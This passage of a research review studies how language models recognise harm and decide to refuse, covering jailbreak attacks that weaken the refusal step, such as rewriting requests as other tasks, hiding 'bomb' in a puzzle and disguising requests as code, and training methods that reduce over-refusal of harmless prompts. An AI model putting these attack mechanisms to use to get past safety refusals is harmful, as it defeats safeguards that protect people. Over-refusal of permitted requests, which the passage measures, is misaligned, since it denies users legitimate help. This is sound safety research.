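Attacks differ in which step they weaken, as Chua and colleagues had also found. Weng and colleagues compared several kinds of attack in three models. Attacks that rewrote the request as a different task succeeded most often, and they produced the weakest harm signal and little refusal signal. Attacks refined by an automated process left a stronger harm signal, but the refusal signal was still weak.

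Yeo and colleagues found a similar difference between models. They compared successful attack-styled prompts with blunt versions of the same requests, which the model refused. In Llama, refusal features were 40% less active on the attack prompts, and harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%. The attacks on Llama therefore seem to have worked mainly at the step from harm to refusal, while those on Gemma weakened both sets of features.

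The two measurements are also useful together. Weng and colleagues trained a classifier on them to decide, before the model replied, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested it on ordinary requests and on requests that eight models had previously handled wrongly. Three error rates averaged 30% with both measurements, 35% with refusal writing alone and 38% with harm recognition alone. When they reduced each measurement to a single number per prompt, the advantage over the better one alone shrank to an average of 1.5 percentage points, so much of the benefit came from layer-by-layer detail.

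### What training adds

These studies support the view that training mainly links refusal to information the base model already has. In the 18 model pairs, refusal writing grew while harm decodability did not. With only 30 test pairs, a single probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The comparison could therefore have missed small improvements in particular models, but it would have detected a large improvement across models.

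Olmo's training history supports the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral directions formed during pretraining and that later training rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the base model's direction for separating harmful from harmless prompts. That is about twice the value expected by chance, so the base model had at most a faint version of the refusal direction.

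Lindsey and colleagues propose the same account for Claude, in which pretraining teaches many separate categories of harm and fine-tuning connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. Their evidence is that feature dictionaries built only from pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is limited because pretraining text contains few refusals, so a dictionary built from it would be unlikely to include features for them even if the model had them.

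A base model can also refuse selectively without further training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of the base Olmo 3 7B's replies to XSTest. When those tokens were an opening typical of written reasoning, the model's pattern of refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones was much closer to that of the trained versions. Olmo's earlier training data included model-written reasoning and some refusals, so the result shows that the model had this ability before post-training, but not that it could learn it from ordinary text alone.

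### Harm or its usual vocabulary

Training may link refusal to a judgement of harm or to the words that usually accompany harm. Base models contain a lot of information about both. The probes in these studies have the same problems as those in the previous section, and some of the findings fit the vocabulary explanation fairly well.

Weng and colleagues found the clearest harm signal in early attention blocks, but *False Sense of Security* suggests that probes on such early layers can do well by detecting wording. The paired prompts in JailbreakBench have matched sentence structure, which removes one source of error, but they still differ in vocabulary, and Weng and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text classifier.

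Their results on over-refusal also suggest that the harm signal partly reflects surface cues. The safe XSTest prompts that the models refused had higher harm readings than those they answered, though lower than AdvBench's harmful prompts. Since all the XSTest prompts compared here are harmless, something other than real harm must have raised the readings, most likely alarming words. In these cases, the step from recognition to refusal may have worked normally but started from a mistaken harm reading. This differs from Kwon's result, in which the probe scored many refused prompts as harmless.

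*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) traced refusals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to individual tokens. In the early and middle layers, the main trigger was consistently the word that names the harm, such as "hack" or "steal". A keyword rule would produce this pattern, but so would a model that understands the request, because that word usually carries most of the harmful meaning and the model's activations at that word include information from the words before it.

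The best evidence against a simple keyword rule comes from an attack on Claude. The user hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle, and Claude spelled it out in its reply without refusing. Lindsey and colleagues found that strengthening a bomb-making feature at that word could make Claude refuse immediately, while strengthening features for "bomb" in general raised the chance of a refusal to only 6%. The refusal evidently depended on what the user wanted to do with a bomb, not just on the word. However, this is a single prompt, and the researchers had to raise the bomb-making feature to ten times the level it reached later.

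Claude also refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either one alone. Neither word is enough to trigger the refusal, so the model must combine them. It is harder to tell whether the model infers the danger, because safety warnings often mention the two chemicals together, and a model could learn the pair as a cue just as it could learn a single alarming word.

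Patching could distinguish these explanations if the prompts shared their vocabulary. Researchers could take attention updates from two XSTest prompts, one about killing a Python process and one about killing a person, and insert each into a request for a soup recipe. If both updates strengthened the refusal signal equally, the path would be carrying the word "kill". If only the update from the prompt about killing a person strengthened it, the path would be carrying something much closer to harm.

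## Changing the training data to see what refusals depend on

If a model refuses requests because of a surface cue, such as a role-play frame, developers should be able to weaken that habit by training it on data in which the cue no longer predicts harm. The model should then refuse fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones. But it could also improve in this way by learning exceptions. After training on requests for soup recipes inside role-play frames, it might answer harmless requests in those frames and still refuse them in other frames. The most informative tests therefore use kinds of prompt that the training didn't include.

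New training can also make a model more or less ready to refuse in general. A statistic called d′, from signal detection theory, helps separate this from a real improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones:

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful prompts refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless prompts refused})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2. If it becomes more likely to refuse without getting better at telling the two apart, it might refuse 98% and 50%, and d′ stays at about 2. The d′ values below are calculated from published rates and are rough, because a model's internal scores may not form bell curves and a harmless reply isn't always a refusal.

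### Harmless fragments that trigger refusal

Xue and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request also refuses what remains of the request once the harm is removed. They call these remainders refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events without the harm. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer its own rewrite, they had it try again.

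One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. GPT-4o rewrote this as a question about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. It then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the training text than the last.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B refused each wording. Most of this model's refusals had already been removed, and Xue and colleagues then trained it to refuse again, with a weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on helpful answers.

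| Wording | Filing-cabinet example | Refused before training | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access a filing cabinet and retrieve office documents, legally and securely | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Level 1: same content in new words | The procedure for doing this legally and securely | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Level 2: may drop one element | The same task without "legally" | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Level 3: may drop anything | Obtain documents safely from an office | 2.0% | 45.4% |

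Paraphrasing made almost no difference to refusals, so the model wasn't matching exact phrases. Refusals fell mainly when the rewording left out the objects and events in the original request. In this experiment, refusals seem to depend more on a request's topic than on its particular words.

It is harder to say how much of the 71% is due to the triggers. In a separate comparison, Xue and colleagues trained the same model on refusals plus everyday instructions, and it refused 57% of ordinary user prompts and 96% of school maths problems. If the run in the table was similar, the 45% at level 3 may reflect only a general readiness to refuse. The looser wordings can also be less suspicious to begin with. Before the new training, Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers but only 3% of the level 3 versions. Afterwards, it refused 67% and 32%, increases of 45 and 29 points.

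Xue and colleagues also found that the ordinary prompts Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the prompts it answered did. But the triggers share most of their content with the harmful requests, so closeness to those requests could produce the same result.

### Training on the harmless remainders

The proposed fix is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and train the model on these pairs alongside the refusals. Xue and colleagues used 248 such pairs in place of about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca.

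| Test, Llama 3 8B | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below their level before training, but every refusal rate in this table is higher than it was before training. The improvement over Alpaca is still large, and a lower readiness to refuse can't explain all of it, because refusals of maths problems fell from 96% to 1% while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 99% to 92%.

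The maths result also makes the comparison suspect. Maths problems share hardly any content with harmful requests, so triggers don't explain why a model would refuse nearly all of them. Xue and colleagues got a cleaner comparison with reinforcement learning, after which neither version refused any maths problems. Using triggers instead of Alpaca cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts from 67% to 18%, but it also raised compliance with SORRY-Bench's harmful requests from 8% to 25%.

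Another experiment suggests that the model learned exceptions close to the examples it saw. Xue and colleagues repeated the supervised training with the level 2 and level 3 rewordings as the harmless data. Refusal rates on ordinary user prompts were then 55% and 60%, compared with 21% for the original triggers and 57% for Alpaca. A model learning to judge harm should have benefited from harmless requests about documents and offices, even loosely worded ones. The original triggers did help with maths and database tasks, which look nothing like them, so the benefit isn't confined to near-copies. But on sensitive topics, where the distinction matters most, the repaired model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

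### Training on harmless prompts in attack style

The same approach can target attack signatures. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* started with 5,000 harmful attack-styled prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each from the model being studied. The researchers kept the prompts for which some but not all replies were harmful, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe replies and trained on half of the pairs.

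In a second version of the training, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written like attacks, and paired the harmless ones with the model's own helpful answers. The table shows results for a random half of the harmful prompts.

| Training, Llama-3-8B | Harmful attacks answered | Harmless attack-styled prompts refused, WildJailbreak | The same, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused | d′ on WildJailbreak |
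|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% | 1.96 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% | 1.59 |
| Harmful attacks only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% | 1.07 |
| Harmful and harmless attack-styled prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% | 1.94 |

Training on harmful attacks alone made the model safer by one measure, but it roughly halved d′. The model became much more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack, and worse at telling which of these prompts were harmful. We would expect this from the invented training set in the opening section, because every prompt in the new data was harmful and had an attack signature.

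Adding the harmless prompts brought d′ back to where it started. The finished model answers fewer harmful attacks than the original and refuses more harmless prompts, as if it had only become more cautious. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, d′ fell from 1.90 to 1.00 and then recovered only to 1.43. The added prompts undid damage from the rest of the training, but neither model shows signs of judging harm better than it did originally.

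The 8B model trained on the hardest harmful prompts, instead of a random half, answered only 5.1% of the attacks but refused 49% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

The added examples all came from WildJailbreak, so results on WildGuardMix give some evidence about whether their effect extends to new prompts. Adding them cut the 8B model's refusals by 49 percentage points on WildJailbreak and by 35 on WildGuardMix, so most of the benefit carried over. However, the two collections share several developers and may contain similar attack styles. Refusals of plain harmless prompts also halved, although the training contained no such prompts, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the model becoming more willing to answer in general.

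Unfamiliar attacks are a harder test. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on attack-styled versions of both harmful and harmless requests. WildJailbreak's attacks then succeeded 7% of the time, down from 70%, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 51%.

### The same prompts with different replies

A model trained on additional harmless prompts may have only memorised a new set of exceptions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the replies. They trained four base models on 1,024 everyday instructions and 256 harmful prompts. In the original data, the reply to a harmful prompt usually opens with a stock refusal sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim moved, replaced or removed that sentence.

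The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after each kind of training. OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Reply to harmful prompts in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
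| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

The thank-you line has nothing to do with refusing, yet it caused almost as much over-refusal as the refusal sentence did. A likely explanation is that any fixed opening gives the model one first word that suits every harmful prompt, so it can learn to choose that word from a crude cue. Without a fixed opening, the first words depend on the request, so a reply about counterfeit money may begin with "counterfeiting". Kim and Kim also found that the model's choice of first word was more concentrated after training with the refusal sentence, on both harmful prompts and XSTest's safe ones.

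A lower general readiness to refuse doesn't explain these results well. A model that had become more permissive should have complied with noticeably more harmful prompts on the harder benchmarks, but compliance on HarmBench was 25% whether or not the training replies contained the refusal sentence. Without the sentence, compliance was slightly lower on WildJailbreak (17% against 19%) and slightly higher on SORRY-Bench (29% against 27%). The AdvBench results can't rule out this explanation, because compliance there was near zero throughout.

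In another experiment, Kim and Kim tied refusal to single words. They trained five versions of the model, each with its own chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". The training replies gave only reasons, unless the harmful prompt contained the chosen word, in which case the reply also included the refusal sentence. About 51 of the 256 replies included it. They then tested every version on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

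Each version answered fewer of the harmless prompts containing its own word than the other four did on average. The "shoot" version answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, while the others answered 88–90%. Across the five words, the gap ranged from 6 to 17 percentage points. With 50 prompts per word, chance could explain any one of these gaps, but all five went in the same direction. The five versions were trained on the same harmful prompts and differed only in which replies contained the refusal sentence, so the results are direct evidence that training can turn a word into a cue for refusal.

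XSTest and OKTest are also good tests here because the training data contained no harmless prompts chosen to sound alarming, so the gain from leaving out the refusal sentence can't come from learning exceptions. The gain shows that the model relies less on alarming words, but it's less clear what it uses instead. Reasons that name the requested act may teach the model to recognise the names of crimes, and none of the tests required it to infer harm that the prompt didn't state.

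Some of the effect may not require learning. Kim and Kim gave the base model, with no further training, two sample replies to harmful prompts and three ordinary examples in its context. Llama answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts when the sample replies gave only reasons, compared with 52% when they opened with a refusal sentence. Two examples can hardly teach a model which words accompany harm, so the refusal sentence may partly work by making a refusal an easy way to begin a reply, however the model judges the request.

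### Training on reasoning about consequences

Wu and colleagues also held the prompts fixed but changed the reasoning before the reply. They collected 2,400 harmful prompts and 1,600 harmless ones with sensitive content, then had a larger Qwen3 model write reasoning about the likely consequences of answering each. For comparison, they made one version with ordinary safety reasoning and one with no reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on their own benchmark, where the user's stated background conflicts with the question, and on XSTest.

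| Training | Harmful questions answered after an innocent background | Harmless questions refused after a suspicious background | d′ | XSTest requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 0.37 | 65.6% |
| Replies without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 0.55 | 68.7% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 0.89 | 70.6% |

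Over-refusal on the benchmark rose from 26% to 53%. The model mainly became more likely to refuse overall, which accounts for much of the fall in harmful answers. But d′ also rose, so the model now separates harmful from harmless questions somewhat better.

Little of that improvement is clearly due to thinking about consequences. Training on ordinary safety reasoning for the same prompts raised d′ to 0.73, and the benchmark has only 150 groups of questions, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.89 could be due to chance. Mistral-7B showed a similar gap, 0.61 against 0.81, which makes a small real benefit more plausible. But Mistral reached 0.71 when trained on replies without reasoning, so reasoning in itself didn't reliably help.

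XSTest is a weaker test of how the model handles new prompts than it was for Kim and Kim's models, because half of the harmless training prompts closely resemble XSTest's own. Wu and colleagues had a language model write that half, asking it for innocent requests containing sensitive keywords, on tasks such as ending a computer process or defeating a boss in a game. The model improved by five points on this familiar kind of harmless prompt but got much worse on the less familiar kind. One would expect this result if the model had learned that certain alarming words are acceptable and had otherwise become more cautious.

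Wu and colleagues also estimated which parts of the prompt most influenced the first six tokens of each model's output. Only the model trained on consequences gave clearly more weight to the question than to the background. This fits their view that the model attends to outcomes, but those six tokens are the start of its written reasoning and come before any decision to refuse.

### Training the internal signals together

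The last approach works on activations as well as on replies. As an earlier section explained, a jailbreak can succeed by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to prevent this by tying the two signals together. For a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

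Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activations at the instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activations at the template token and the refusal direction, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If a harmful prompt has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$, the penalty is 0 + 0.3, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the penalty is the sum of the positive cosines, so training pushes both signals down to zero. Chua and colleagues apply similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where harm can become detectable even if the model missed it in the prompt.

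The formula raises each signal separately on the same prompts and has no term that links them, so any connection between them has to form indirectly. The two directions did become more alike in the layers that the penalty targeted, which suggests that some connection formed.

HARC also includes ordinary refusal training and a strong penalty for changing the model's word predictions on everyday conversations. The table shows the results of adding these parts one at a time. The harm score is the average rating that GPT-4o gave to replies under three kinds of attack, rescaled from 0 to 1.

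| Training | Harm score, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refused | Harm score, Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Plus the penalty for changed predictions | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Plus the penalties on the two signals | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

Most of the drop in over-refusal comes from preserving the model's ordinary predictions. The penalties on the signals then removed about half of the remaining harm and slightly reduced over-refusal, by about seven prompts for Llama. A change in how readily the model refuses can't produce both effects.

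The harmless training data consisted of everyday conversations, so XSTest's alarmingly worded prompts were a new kind for this model. The improvement on XSTest fits Kwon's finding that models refuse many prompts that a harm probe scores as harmless. Those refusals should disappear if refusal follows the harm signal more closely. But the harmfulness direction may partly reflect wording, so training could also have tied refusal more tightly to wording.

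The attack results are also an incomplete test because all the prompts, though new to the model, were harmful. A model that had learned to distrust persuasion or elaborate fiction would do equally well, and Chua and colleagues did not test harmless requests written in the same forms.

In larger models, HARC improved safety but also increased over-refusal. It cut the average harm score over four attacks from 0.62 to 0.06 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.52 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-72B. Refusals on XSTest, an over-refusal test, rose from 4.8% to 6.5% for Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% for Qwen. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, Qwen's refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

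HARC also depends on the model already having a harm signal, which Chua and colleagues conclude the method amplifies but doesn't create. When an attack disguised the request as code, the smaller models' activations stayed close to those for harmless prompts even after training, and the harm score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 for Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 for Qwen.
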